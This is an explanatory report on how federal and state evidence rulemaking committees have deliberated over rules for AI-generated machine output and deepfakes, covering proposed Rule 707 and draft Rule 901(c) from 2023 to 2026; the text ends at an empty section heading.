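# How Evidence Rulemaking Bodies Have Deliberated over Machine-Generated and AI-Altered Evidence

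## What evidence rules require and how they are changed

The Federal Rules of Evidence determine what judges and juries in United States federal courts may consider as proof. Congress enacted them in 1975, and a committee of judges and lawyers, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (the Evidence Committee), drafts changes to them. Since 2023 the Evidence Committee has worked on two questions raised by artificial intelligence (AI). The first is when a party may present a software program's conclusion to a jury without an expert witness to explain it. The second is what a judge should do when one side offers a recording as genuine and the other says it is a deepfake, meaning that someone fabricated or altered it with AI.

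In August 2025 the committee published a proposed rule on software, Rule 707, for public comment. In May 2026 it rewrote the rule and held it back for more study. It has kept a rule on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), as a working draft that it has discussed but neither approved nor published. State committees and legislatures have taken up the same questions. Federal progress is slow, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

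Most of the argument concerns a handful of ordinary evidence rules, and it is hard to follow without them.

### Admissibility and weight

In a jury trial, the judge decides whether the jury may hear a piece of evidence (its admissibility), and the jury decides how much it should count (its weight). A judge may admit a night watchman's testimony that he saw the burglar even though he has bad eyesight. The defense may then show the jury how bad his eyes are to reduce the weight they give his testimony. When a case has no jury, the judge decides both questions.

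Under the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (House Judiciary Committee, 2025), relevant evidence is admissible unless the Constitution, a statute or another rule excludes it (Rule 402). Evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency" to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable (Rule 401). A judge may exclude relevant evidence when a danger such as unfair prejudice or misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof (Rule 403). When one party (the proponent) offers an item, the party disputing it (the challenger) therefore generally has to point to a rule that excludes it.

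Many rules make admission depend on some further fact, and Rule 104 governs how that fact must be shown. For most such facts, the proponent must persuade the judge that the fact is more likely true than not. The Supreme Court set this preponderance standard in *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987), as the text of Rule 104(a) does not specify one. Rule 104(b) sets a lower bar where an item is relevant only if some other fact is true, requiring enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that fact. The Court explained this sufficiency standard in *Huddleston v. United States* (1988).

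Suppose a seller denies writing a letter, and the judge personally thinks there is a 30 percent chance that he wrote it. The judge would exclude the letter under the preponderance standard but let the jury see it under the sufficiency standard if reasonable jurors could look at the same evidence and put the chance above 50 percent.

Furman (2026), writing as the committee's chair in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, reported that some judges had applied the lower standard to requirements that call for the higher one. In May 2026 the committee voted unanimously to seek public comment on wording that would add the preponderance standard to the text of Rule 104(a).

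### Authentication

Before a jury sees a letter, photograph or recording, the party offering it must authenticate it. Under the sufficiency standard in Rule 901(a), that means producing enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what the party says it is. Rule 901(b) lists examples of how to do this. The simplest is testimony from a witness with knowledge (Rule 901(b)(1)), such as the person who took the photograph.

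Rule 901(b)(9) allows a proponent to authenticate an item by describing a process or system and showing that it "produces an accurate result." The other examples in Rule 901(b) tie a particular item to its source, whereas this one is about whether a machine works. Edward Imwinkelried, a law professor who has called for its repeal, described it as "an apple among oranges." Daniel Capra, the law professor who researches and drafts for the Evidence Committee as its Reporter, agreed in an October 2025 memo that the wording conflates authenticity and reliability. He advised against repeal because the rule may still be useful for simple devices such as electric scales and blood pressure machines.

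Rule 901(b)(9) seems to play only a small role in practice. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, covers federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 and found only nineteen that addressed authentication under the rule. The proponent had relied on the rule in just two of them, and thirteen mentioned a witness with knowledge as another route. The sample leaves out a great deal because judges admit most exhibits without writing an opinion, but it includes courts that used the rule to test accuracy. A federal court in Mississippi, for instance, refused to accept certificates for movement data from a UPS truck because they did not address the accuracy of the system that produced it.

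Rule 902(13), which dates from 2017, lets a qualified person certify in writing that an electronic process produced a record and that the process gives accurate results, so the proponent doesn't have to call a live witness. The certificate settles where the record came from, but the committee's explanatory note left the other side free to object that the information is unreliable.

### Experts, and why hearsay does not reach machines

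An ordinary witness may give an opinion only if it rests on what the witness perceived, and not if it draws on scientific, technical or other specialized knowledge (Rule 701). Opinions of that kind belong to experts, and Rule 702 governs them. The proponent must show, by the preponderance standard, that

- the expert's specialized knowledge will help the jury,
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data,
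- it is the product of reliable principles and methods, and
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

These four requirements are the expert-witness standard, and most of the debate over software concerns whether to apply them to software too. The words "more likely than not" entered Rule 702 only in 2023. Capra explained in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* that lower courts had been treating defects in reliability as matters of weight for the jury. The amendment assigned them to the judge. The accompanying note singles out forensic evidence and suggests that an expert should not claim a "zero rate of error."

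The rule against hearsay covers a statement that someone made outside the trial and that a party offers to prove the truth of what it asserts. Rule 801 defines a statement as a *person's* assertion and the declarant as the *person* who made it. Under that wording, a machine-generated match score has no declarant, so it cannot be hearsay.

Furman's report reaches the same result by way of purpose: the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. This can look backwards, because the impossibility of cross-examination is exactly why the evidence is worrying. But the hearsay rule works by pressing the proponent to bring the speaker to court, and with a program there is no speaker to bring. (If a person typed an assertion into the program, that part is still a person's statement, and the hearsay rule applies to it as usual.)

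This consequence matters most in criminal cases. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors violated a defendant's right to confront witnesses when a forensic expert told the jury what an absent analyst had written about a drug test. If software produces the result on its own, then under the usual view of hearsay there is no absent analyst to call.

### Two problems that AI raises

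The Evidence Committee has divided its AI work into two categories, machine output and deepfakes. Machine output covers conclusions, predictions and matches that software produced and that the proponent openly offers as such. Furman gives the example of a machine-learning program that compares two works of art for similarity.

Machine output and deepfakes are both made by AI, but they lead to different disputes. With machine output, the parties agree on where the item came from but dispute whether it is right. Authentication does not help much, because a printout can be genuine and still give a wrong answer. With a deepfake, the parties dispute where the item came from. The expert-witness standard does not fit, because the proponent presents the recording as a record of events, not as the result of a method. The committee therefore used Rule 702 as its model for machine output and has looked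 to Rule 901 for deepfakes.

Some items could fall under either heading. If a party uses AI to sharpen a blurry security video and tells the court, the dispute is most naturally about machine output, namely whether the software recovered detail that was there or invented it. If the party does not disclose the sharpening, the dispute becomes one about authenticity.

### A facial-recognition match

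Suppose a shop camera films a robbery. A police officer loads a still from the footage into a facial-recognition program, which searches a database of photographs and returns the defendant's picture with a similarity score of 94. The officer does not know how the program works or how often it errs. The prosecutor wants the jury to hear about the match and calls only the officer to present it.

Relevance is easy to establish because the match makes it at least somewhat more probable that the defendant was the robber. Authentication is nearly as easy. The officer who ran the search can testify that the printout shows what the program returned, and a certificate under Rule 902(13) might make that testimony unnecessary. A judge who follows the Mississippi court's approach would want some showing that the program gives accurate results, but for authentication that showing has to meet only the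 sufficiency standard. The prosecutor may also be able to avoid the issue by relying on the officer as a witness with knowledge. The hearsay objection fails because no person made the statement.

The remaining standard is Rule 702, which governs expert witnesses. If a human face examiner had compared the two images and announced a match, the prosecutor would have had to persuade the judge that the examiner had used reliable methods and applied them reliably here. But Rule 702 refers to a *witness* who testifies as an expert. The officer does not claim to be an expert, and the program is not a witness. Furman describes such an officer as someone who merely "pressed the button," and the report concludes that Rule 702 is "not clearly applicable" to what the officer presents. Rule 707 would fill this gap, in which a program's conclusion might face hardly any test even though the same conclusion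 from a person would face a demanding one.

"Not clearly applicable" leaves room for argument, and the defense has several options under the present rules. It can argue that the officer is passing on an opinion based on specialized knowledge, which Rule 701 bars a lay witness from giving. It can ask the judge to exclude the match under Rule 403 because it will mislead jurors, who could easily mistake a score of 94 for a 94 percent chance that the two faces belong to one man. The judge may also appoint a neutral expert under Rule 706. If all of this fails, the defense can still dispute the weight of the match before the jury, but cross-examining the officer will yield little because he does not know the answers. One of the main points of disagreement is whether these tools are enough without a new rule.

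### A disputed voice recording

Suppose a tenant sues her landlord for harassment and offers a thirty-second recording from her phone in which a man's voice threatens to burn her car. The landlord testifies that he never said it and that the recording must be fake.

The tenant's burden is light. She can testify that she made the recording during a call with the landlord and that it is a fair record of what she heard. If she was not on the call, Rule 901(b)(5) allows a person familiar with the landlord's voice to identify it. Under Rule 801(d)(2), the landlord's own statements are not hearsay when the tenant offers them against him. The judge decides under Rule 901(a) only whether a reasonable jury could believe the tenant, and her sworn account will normally be enough. The landlord's denial is also evidence, but it goes to the jury along with the recording. A judge who thought the recording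 was probably fake would still have to let the jury hear it, unless Rule 403 or some other rule gave a reason to keep it out.

This arrangement relies on a witness who knows a voice to recognize it. The committee explains in the note to its working draft that even an honest witness can mistake a deepfake for a voice they know, and that anyone can now make a convincing fake cheaply. The working draft would therefore raise the tenant's burden to the preponderance standard, but only after the landlord had produced evidence of fabrication.

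The landlord may be lying, and because people know that deepfakes exist, he can more plausibly dismiss genuine evidence as fake. Writers on the subject call this advantage the liar's dividend. Present law offers some protection against it, and the committee's note cites two cases. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily anyone can fake a text message, because the defense had not connected it to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal court in New York overturned a judgment for the defendant after defense counsel had told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured." So the landlord's lawyer cannot simply play on the jury's general unease about AI. The landlord can still testify and deny everything, and he loses nothing by it unless the jury disbelieves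 him.

### How a federal rule changes

In the Rules Enabling Act of 1934, Congress gave the Supreme Court formal power to write the federal courts' rules. But when the Court submitted a set of evidence rules in 1973, Congress blocked them from taking effect without its approval and then enacted its own amended version. Most later changes have gone through the Court and, in practice, through committees of the Judicial Conference, the judiciary's main policy-making body. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Overview for the Bench, Bar, and Public* describes a process of at least seven stages that normally takes two to three years.

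1. **The Evidence Committee considers a suggestion.** Anyone may send one in writing. The Reporter analyzes it and, if the members are interested, drafts a rule and an explanatory note. The committee usually meets twice a year.
2. **The public comments.** The Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure, which everyone calls the Standing Committee, must first approve publication. The public then normally has six months to send comments, and the Evidence Committee holds hearings.
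3. **The Evidence Committee looks again.** It may adopt the rule, drop it or revise it. A substantial revision can mean another round of comment.
4. **The Standing Committee reviews the final version.** It may accept, reject or modify it.
5. **The Judicial Conference votes,** normally at its September session.
6. **The Supreme Court adopts the rule** and sends it to Congress by May 1.
7. **Congress has until December 1 to intervene.** If it passes no law to reject, modify or defer the rule, the rule takes effect.

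A recent amendment to Rule 801, on witnesses' earlier inconsistent statements, went through the later stages on schedule. The Standing Committee gave final approval in June 2025, and the proposal went to the Supreme Court that October. The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) adopted it by order on April 8, effective December 1, 2026. Rule 707, by contrast, reached the third stage, where the committee agreed that the rewritten version would need another round of comment. Rule 901(c) has not moved past the first stage.

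Congress can also bypass this procedure and write an evidence rule itself. It did so in 1994 with Rules 413 to 415, which let juries hear about a defendant's other sexual offenses. The Judicial Conference recommended a different version, but Congress kept its own. Any rule that creates or changes a privilege, such as the one between lawyer and client, must be approved by an act of Congress.

U.S. Courts' *Rules Committees* (2026) lists nine members of the Evidence Committee for the summer of 2026. The chair is Furman, a federal trial judge in New York. The other members are two federal trial judges, a federal appeals judge, a justice of the Indiana Supreme Court, two lawyers in private practice, a federal public defender and a Justice Department official. The Justice Department and the public defender often represent opposite sides in criminal cases, so the committee hears both sides from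 its own members on subjects like facial recognition. By statute the members come from the bench and the bar, and no seat is reserved for a scientist or an engineer, which helps explain why the committee decided in May 2026 to bring in technical experts before going further. Membership also changes while a proposal is pending. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), four of the nine terms were due to end that year, although Capra has been Reporter since 1996.

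### State rules

The federal rules bind only federal courts, and each state controls the evidence law of its own courts. State courts hold the great majority of American criminal trials and would ordinarily try both the robbery and harassment cases above. Many states have modeled their rules on the federal ones, often keeping the same numbering. For example, paragraph (9) of Tennessee's Rule 901, as published by Tennessee Courts, covers processes and systems in nearly the same words as the federal rule.

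The copies are not exact, though. Tennessee presumes a document trustworthy after thirty years, while the federal rule requires twenty, and the official comment to Tennessee's Rule 901 makes the trial judge the "arbiter of authentication issues." Read literally, that comment gives the judge more say over the tenant's recording than the federal rule does.

A state that models its evidence rules on the federal ones can also change them before the federal committee acts. *URE Committee Agenda and materials* (2025), from the Utah Supreme Court Advisory Committee on the Rules of Evidence, shows that drafts of Utah's Rules 702, 707 and 901 were pending in January 2025, seven months before the proposed federal Rule 707 went out for comment.

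## The federal committee's work from 2023 to 2026

*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* dates the start of the Evidence Committee's work on AI to October 2023. Over the next three years the committee held seven regular meetings, published one proposed AI rule for comment and adopted none.

### First discussions and drafts

The committee began by hosting two symposia, in Minneapolis and Washington, where outside legal and technical experts told members that generative AI (software that produces new text, images, audio or video) was a real problem they needed to address. According to Furman, one member recalled in 2026 that these sessions were mostly about understanding AI, particularly for people who did not use it.

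At the Washington meeting on April 19, 2024, invited panelists discussed several possible rule changes. One was a new Rule 901(c) on deepfakes, written by Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge who teaches at Duke, and Maura Grossman, a professor at the University of Waterloo. The committee's own current draft has the same number but different text. After the meeting, the committee reported that it would wait and see. Grimm told Law360 that the judiciary was right to move carefully but that some change was necessary (*Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*).

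In New York on November 8, 2024, the committee decided to draft two rules, one on machine output and one on deepfakes. Law360, in *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules*, reported that members saw the machine-output rule as more urgent and meant to keep the deepfake rule in draft indefinitely so that a sudden need would not catch them off guard. Elizabeth Shapiro, who represents the Justice Department on the committee, wanted a text "in the bullpen," ready if needed. The Standing Committee heard about this work in January 2025 and gave no substantive feedback, according to the minutes from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025).

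### Rule 707 goes out for comment

On May 2, 2025, the committee approved Rule 707 for public comment. Furman sent the recommendation to the Standing Committee on May 15.

The members chose not to publish Rule 901(c) but kept it on the agenda for the fall. According to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*, they saw less need for public comment on deepfakes and were content to have a provision they could move forward quickly if problems arose.

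The Standing Committee approved Rule 707 for publication on June 10, 2025. Publication usually means that a committee wants a rule, but according to Furman, the members did not presume that this one would go forward, and they wanted comments partly to find out whether courts needed any rule at all.

The public could comment on the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025) from August 15, 2025, to February 16, 2026. The committee's fall meeting took place during that period, amid a federal government shutdown. The Judicial Conference of the United States (2025) announced in October that the members would meet online on November 5 instead of in New Orleans. The judiciary had run out of money in mid-October and furloughed some court employees. Bloomberg Law reported in *Judiciary Panel Debates AI, Deepfakes as Shutdown Continues* that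 attendees said several times during the three-hour meeting that the lapse in funding had delayed their work.

At the November meeting, several judges wanted to know more about how often deepfakes reach court before they proposed a rule, so Furman suggested a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the judiciary's research arm. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025), the committee also tentatively decided that the explanatory note to Rule 707 should cover, among other things, how the new rule relates to Rule 901(b)(9) and how a proponent might defend software whose workings nobody can explain. The Standing Committee received all this for information in January 2026 and had nothing to vote on.

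Two online hearings followed, both on Rules 707 and 609. Five witnesses spoke on January 15, and several had concerns about the AI rule, according to Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers' Scrutiny* (2026). The committee scheduled three hours for the January 29 hearing, with ten minutes for each witness, according to *Hearing on Proposed Amendments to Rule 609 and new Rule 707* (2026).

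By the deadline the committee had received 59 written comments on Rule 707. Furman counted three that supported it without qualification, 27 that supported it with revisions and 27 that opposed it. Some critics thought any rule premature, while others feared that this one would admit machine output without a supporting expert. Rule 609, published on the same day, drew fifteen comments, and all but one strongly favored it.

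### The meeting of May 7, 2026

At its meeting in Washington on May 7, 2026, the Evidence Committee recommended Rule 609 for final approval but not Rule 707. It discussed deepfakes first because a decision on Rule 901(c) might affect what it did with Rule 707.

Capra had narrowed the deepfake draft from AI in general to generative AI, defined that term, and added a requirement that a party alleging a deepfake give notice before trial. During the discussion, the members shortened the notice clause and agreed that notice need not be in writing. They then discussed whether to publish the draft.

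Furman pointed out that Rule 901(c) could not take effect before December 1, 2028, even if it went out that summer. He suggested that public comment might be a good way to learn what was happening in courtrooms. Rene Valladares, the federal public defender on the committee, wanted to publish. Shapiro, for the Justice Department, said the draft was not ready. Another member objected to the idea of publishing in order to collect information, since the committee normally publishes a proposal when it is ready to change a rule and the public would expect as much. (Information had been part of the reason for publishing Rule 707 the year before.)

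Judge James Dever, who chairs the Standing Committee, suggested following the example of the criminal rules committee, which had held a small conference with outside experts on a draft of its Rule 17, on subpoenas, before publishing it. Dever conceded that this took longer but called deliberation "a feature and not a bug" of rulemaking. Furman concluded that, with so much disagreement among the members, a fall conference was the better course despite another year's delay. He saw no need for a vote, and nobody objected.

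Furman's report to the Standing Committee ten days later makes the committee sound more settled than that. It says the committee is "of the view" that a deepfake amendment is not warranted for now, partly because only fifteen of the judges who answered the survey had faced the issue. The attached minutes show that the members agreed to wait but were split on the need for a rule. One member thought it would be a mistake not to be vigilant, another thought the old rules on forgery were enough, and Valladares wanted to get ahead of the problem.

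The committee spent less time on Rule 707. Capra had prepared three redrafts, which differed mainly over when the proponent must call an expert. The members preferred the middle version, which ordinarily requires an expert but lets a judge accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. That version would need a second round of public comment, which they decided not to start yet. Shapiro said the Justice Department would rather have no Rule 707 at all. Nicole Owens, a federal defender from Idaho who attended as a guest, said defenders were already seeing machine-generated evidence in their cases. The members voted unanimously to carry the redraft over to the fall, though not all of them wanted the rule.

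The committee's decisions that day, as Furman reported them, were these:

| Proposal | Decision | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 609 (past convictions) | Recommend final approval | 7–2 |
| Rule 902(1) (records of Indian tribes) | Seek publication | 8–1 |
| Rule 104 (standards of proof) | Seek publication | Unanimous |
| Rule 707 (machine output) | Redraft and study at the fall conference | Unanimous |
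| Rule 901(c) (deepfakes) | Study at the fall conference | No vote |

Overley (2026) reported in the Law360 article *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* that the advisers had agreed to "dramatically delay action." Furman saw some advantage in the delay, because the committee could now consider the two rules side by side and perhaps publish them together.

### The Standing Committee in June 2026

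The Standing Committee met on June 3 and 4. Furman's report listed both AI drafts as information items, so the Evidence Committee was not asking for approval of either. On June 4 Furman described an AI video of himself that someone had posted on social media. It showed him as a maniacal Nazi who had sent a private equity executive to prison "for being a Republican," as Law360 reported in *Deepfake Mocks Judge Spearheading Judiciary Deepfake Rule*. Nobody had offered the video in court, so it is little help in deciding whether judges need a rule.

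### The Boston meeting of October 15, 2026

The fall conference took place in Boston on October 15, and the public could attend in person or online, according to PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026). In May the members had planned two morning panels and an afternoon discussion of what they heard. On the first panel, AI experts would explain where the technology was heading and which terms a rule should use. On the second, criminal and civil litigators would say whether they were running into deepfakes. One member asked for plaintiffs' lawyers in particular, and Shapiro offered to help find speakers.

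The Justice Department was also preparing to survey administrative law judges, who hear disputes over matters such as disability benefits and often deal with people who have no lawyer. It hoped to have results in September. Richard Sullivan, the federal appeals judge on the committee, was due to leave at the end of that month after more than five years as a member.

Interested groups tried to shape the agenda. Lawyers for Civil Justice, which represents corporations and defense lawyers, sent the committee questions for the speakers in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. The group understood the purpose of the symposium to be deciding whether the two rules were necessary before deciding how to word them.

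Capra circulated a memo on September 15 with the current text of Rule 901(c), still labeled a working draft. He proposed adding to its note a list of facts that could support a claim of fabrication, such as missing metadata or gaps in the record of who had held a file. The fullest account of the memo and the meeting comes from a commentator, Markus Brinsa, who published it five days after the event. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, the day opened with the deepfake panel, which included:

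- Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, who works on content provenance (records of how a file was made and changed)
- Devin Norder, a director of product management at Meta, who works on watermarks for the media that Meta's AI generates
- Hany Farid of Dartmouth
- V.S. Subrahmanian of Northwestern University
- James Horan of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency
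- an expert witness in digital forensics
- a litigation support lead from the federal defender system

Anderson and Norder were pessimistic about anyone's ability to spot a good fake, and their warning got most of the attention. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) led with it the next day. Anderson and Norder both work on labeling synthetic media, the main alternative to detecting it, and their employers make the tools that produce it. They therefore have expertise, but also a stake in whether detection works. Brinsa makes much the same point and adds that they were not the only experts present.

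### Where the two drafts stand

There is no sign that the committee approved or abandoned either rule in Boston. Brinsa, writing after the meeting, describes Rule 901(c) as a working draft that the committee has not approved. Law360's early-November story, which has the line about mothballing, attributes the trouble to worries about burdens on litigators, the slowness of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. Its summary mentions no vote. The phrase "inching toward" also suggests that the committee had not yet made a decision, and a committee can leave a draft untouched for years without voting to drop it.

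Shelving Rule 901(c) would change little, because the committee has deliberately held it in reserve since November 2024. In May 2026 Furman still described the aim as a polished text to "hold in abeyance" until courts needed it. Shelving Rule 707 would be a bigger change, because it is the only AI rule the committee has voted to publish, and as recently as May 2026 every member agreed to keep working on it.

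Neither rule is currently open for comment, and judges are applying the existing rules. The version of Rule 707 that the public commented on is out of date, and the redraft has not been published. On the timetable Furman gave in May, a rule published in the summer of 2027 could take effect on December 1, 2029, at the earliest. The Standing Committee next meets on January 5, 2027.

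## Holding machine output to the expert-witness standard

Supporters of Rule 707 think a party should have to meet the expert-witness standard even when it offers a software program's conclusion on paper or through a witness who knows nothing about the software.

Capra gave the fullest defense of this position in an April 2026 memo, which the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules included in its agenda book for May. The federal rules don't require all evidence to be reliable, but they set special reliability tests for hearsay and expert testimony. Machine output offered without an expert can be admitted without passing either test, so it is tested least when nobody in the courtroom can explain it.

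Judges already scrutinize software when an expert relies on it. In *Jackson v. NuVasive*, a federal court in Delaware excluded a damages expert who had used a program to score the importance of patents and could not explain how it calculated the scores. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York court distrusted figures that an expert had checked with Microsoft's chatbot Copilot. The expert could not recall what he had typed, and the court got a different figure each time it entered the same prompt. Capra argued that if an expert has to prove that software is reliable, a party who offers the software's answer without an expert should have to prove it too. This is a strong argument because it relies only on consistency, so it holds even if AI is no worse than human experts.

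Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who had the original idea for the rule, describes its aim as modest. She wants to preserve the scrutiny that software now gets under Rule 702 and stop parties from avoiding it by removing the human expert.

### The published text

Rule 707, as the committee published it in August 2025, applies only when "machine-generated evidence is offered without an expert witness." The committee's explanatory note includes in this category both a printout submitted by itself and one introduced through a technician who typed a question and printed the answer. One article had urged the committee to apply the rule even when an expert testifies. Capra replied in November 2025 that this was unworkable because Rule 702 already governs such testimony.

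The evidence must also be of a kind that "would be subject to Rule 702 if testified to by a witness." The judge has to imagine a person testifying to the program's conclusion and ask whether that person would need to be an expert. The rule does not cover a log showing that an employee's badge opened a door at 9:14, because a guard who saw the door open could testify to the same thing. It does cover a program's finding that one person wrote two signatures. This condition largely determines which evidence the rule covers, and many of the rule's critics overlooked it.

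If both conditions hold, the court "may admit the evidence only if it satisfies" the four requirements of Rule 702. Some lawyers read this as an invitation to offer machine output without an expert. Carla Akins, for example, predicted that courts would treat the rule as "authorization rather than restriction." The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal advocacy group, applauded the rule's goals but argued that the text would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. Capra called this a misconception, since parties can already offer machine output without an expert and Rule 707 would only make it harder to admit. He compared the rule to a "Go Back" road sign because he hopes that parties who read it will hire an expert and proceed under Rule 702.

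Capra is right about any court that now checks such output only for authenticity. But some judges may already use Rule 701 to stop lay witnesses from presenting technical conclusions. In their courtrooms, the published text could have helped the proponent by implying that a lay witness is acceptable if the paperwork is good enough.

The proposed rule's last sentence exempts the output of "simple scientific instruments." The committee wanted to spare judges long hearings about devices such as mercury thermometers and electronic scales. Commenters found the phrase vague, and Roth worried that companies would describe complicated proprietary software as "simple math" to qualify for the exemption. By April 2026 Capra had concluded that the exemption was unnecessary, because reporting a temperature does not require an expert.

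### Why the committee wrote a separate rule

Furman gave two reasons why the committee did not instead add a passage on software to Rule 702. The rule had just changed in 2023, and it is a general rule, so a subdivision on machines would be "inappropriately specific and difficult to draft." The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers still preferred amending Rule 702. It suggested adapting the rule's factors to cover machine output whether an expert or a lay witness presents it.

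Reluctance to reopen Rule 702 so soon will fade, but the worry about adding a passage on software to a rule that also covers doctors, accountants and engineers will last longer. A separate rule, however, might be overlooked. Capra, arguing against moving AI out of Rule 702, observed that a novice would look at Rule 702 and might never reach the end of the article on opinion evidence. A lawyer with a printout and no expert has even less reason to look there.

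Much of the support came from people concerned with criminal defendants. The American Civil Liberties Union told the committee that prosecutors often call police officers to testify who used a tool as they were trained to but have no idea how it works. Nicole Owens, the federal defender from Idaho, made a similar point about investigators and records custodians. The New York City Bar Association and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, supported the effort but wanted changes, including a requirement that an expert always lay the foundation.

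The American College of Trial Lawyers saw no need for a more expansive rule. Grimm and Grossman, who had written the 2024 deepfake proposal, also strongly supported Rule 707. In their experience, parties quite often call the wrong person to vouch for technical evidence. They did not expect a hearing in every case, because judges could order early disclosure and set a schedule for challenges.

The Justice Department opposed the rule as unnecessary. It added that the defenders seemed to support the rule because they misunderstood how it would work.

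### The trouble with "machine-generated"

Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Some lawyers worried that it would cover their emails, and one pointed out that the letter she was writing was produced by a machine. Others said it could cover trucking logs, fetal heart monitors, dashboard cameras and MRI scans. Leah Snyder, a lawyer who opposed the rule, thought it covered everything from pocket watches to taillights. Joshua Moore described programs that cross-check public records to find children whom the welfare system has lost track of. He feared that courts would exclude the results just because a machine had helped produce them.

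The Justice Department's list was more careful. It included:

- security footage and recordings of jail calls
- records of when a badge opened a door or a car passed a toll plaza
- the dates and locations that phones attach to photographs
- copies of a phone's contents
- readings from hospital monitors
- reports from accounting software

The department accepted that these should fall outside Rule 707, because judges routinely admit them without an expert. It worried that neither courts nor parties would understand what the rule covered. If a judge applied it by mistake, an injured plaintiff might have to prove the reliability of a hospital monitor whose manufacturer had no part in the case.

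Capra answered that the rule covers only output that would be expert testimony if it came from a person. He thought the committee could have written "evidence" in place of "machine-generated evidence" without changing the rule's scope. That fully answers the objection for emails and dashboard cameras, but it works less well for accounting software that uses AI to classify transactions. Judges now admit such reports as ordinary business records, yet a person who sorted thousands of transactions into categories might well be exercising expertise. Capra's focus on what would take an expert can therefore give a different answer from the Justice Department's focus on what courts routinely admit.

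Several commenters wanted the rule's text to distinguish machines that draw inferences from machines that measure. The New York City Bar Association proposed the phrase "machine-generated inferential evidence." The Marsh Law Firm thought the important question was whether a device "measures or infers," regardless of its complexity. The Innocence Project preferred "machine opinions." Capra thought such changes to the wording would have no legal effect.

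Phone evidence shows why it is still attractive to distinguish copying data from analyzing it. Police often use Cellebrite software to copy the contents of a suspect's phone, and a federal appeals court noted in 2023 that every circuit to consider the question had admitted the copy without an expert. Owens and Roth agreed that a plain copy may need no expert. They wanted the expert-witness standard to apply once software analyzes the copied messages to identify the suspect's key contacts.

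Capra eventually switched to the term "artificial intelligence" because of what he called "the politics of rulemaking." The committee had already rejected "machine learning" twice and "computer-generated" once.

### The May 2026 redraft

The redraft that members preferred has five parts. Part (a) keeps the same trigger but refers to AI instead of machines, and it lists the four requirements rather than just citing Rule 702. Capra kept Rule 702's tests, despite objections from people who wanted tests designed for machines, so that a judge could not find the same software reliable under one rule and unreliable under the other.

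Neither version states the standard of proof in the rule. Rule 702 puts the words "more likely than not" in its opening clause, before the four lettered requirements. The published rule referred only to the lettered part, and the redraft says only that the proponent "must establish" the four points. The committee clearly intends the preponderance standard, which it mentions in the note. But it amended Rule 702 in 2023 partly because judges had missed that standard when the text did not state it. The pending change to Rule 104(a) would supply the standard if it takes effect.

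Under part (b), the proponent must "ordinarily" provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. The expert's role is to persuade the judge, usually before trial at a Daubert hearing, named after the 1993 Supreme Court case that required federal judges to screen scientific testimony. Roth took "provide" to mean that the expert might not have to appear even at the hearing, since parties sometimes submit an expert's conclusions by affidavit. Once the judge admits the output, the proponent may present it to the jury without an expert.

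In "exceptional circumstances" the judge may rely on other proof that the data, methods and application are sound. The committee's examples in the note are convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate. Capra wanted this exception because he doubted that a strict requirement would last as methods of testing AI improve. One commenter, Jeffrey Fazio, wrote that the platform he was developing could already satisfy the standard without a human sponsor. Capra noted Fazio's personal interest and was not sure that such a platform existed yet.

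The wording does not settle whether a good validation study is itself an exceptional circumstance, or whether the proponent also needs some unusual reason for not hiring an expert. Under the first reading, the exception would grow as testing became routine. A company with a widely tested product would argue for that reading.

Part (c) makes the output admissible only if the proponent gives "reasonable notice" of the plan to use it, so that the other side has a fair chance to respond. The published version mentioned notice only in its explanatory note, and the Justice Department was among those who objected. The redraft borrows its flexible approach from Rules 404(b) and 807. Roth pointed out that it lacks their good-cause exception, which a defendant may need if some evidence proves important only during trial.

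Notice alerts the challenger that AI evidence is coming but does not entitle them to the source code, which a vendor may call a trade secret. The committee has repeatedly left that problem to the civil and criminal procedure committees. Capra pointed to a solution from Grimm and Grossman, who think judges should usually allow access under a confidentiality order.

Part (d) replaces the exemption for simple instruments with one for facts that a judge may accept without proof, or judicially notice, under Rule 201 because nobody could reasonably dispute them. Capra's example was a distance from Google Maps. Shapiro, for the Justice Department, called judicial notice "very subjective." At the November 2025 meeting she had asked whether a judge could use it for DNA software that courts had admitted in hundreds of cases, and Roth thought not. The drafting is also imprecise, because part (d) exempts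 *facts* that a judge may notice, while the note describes an exemption for an AI process whose *reliability* a judge may notice. A judge could accept the distance between Boston and Albany without deciding that Google Maps is reliable in general.

### What the new definition catches and misses

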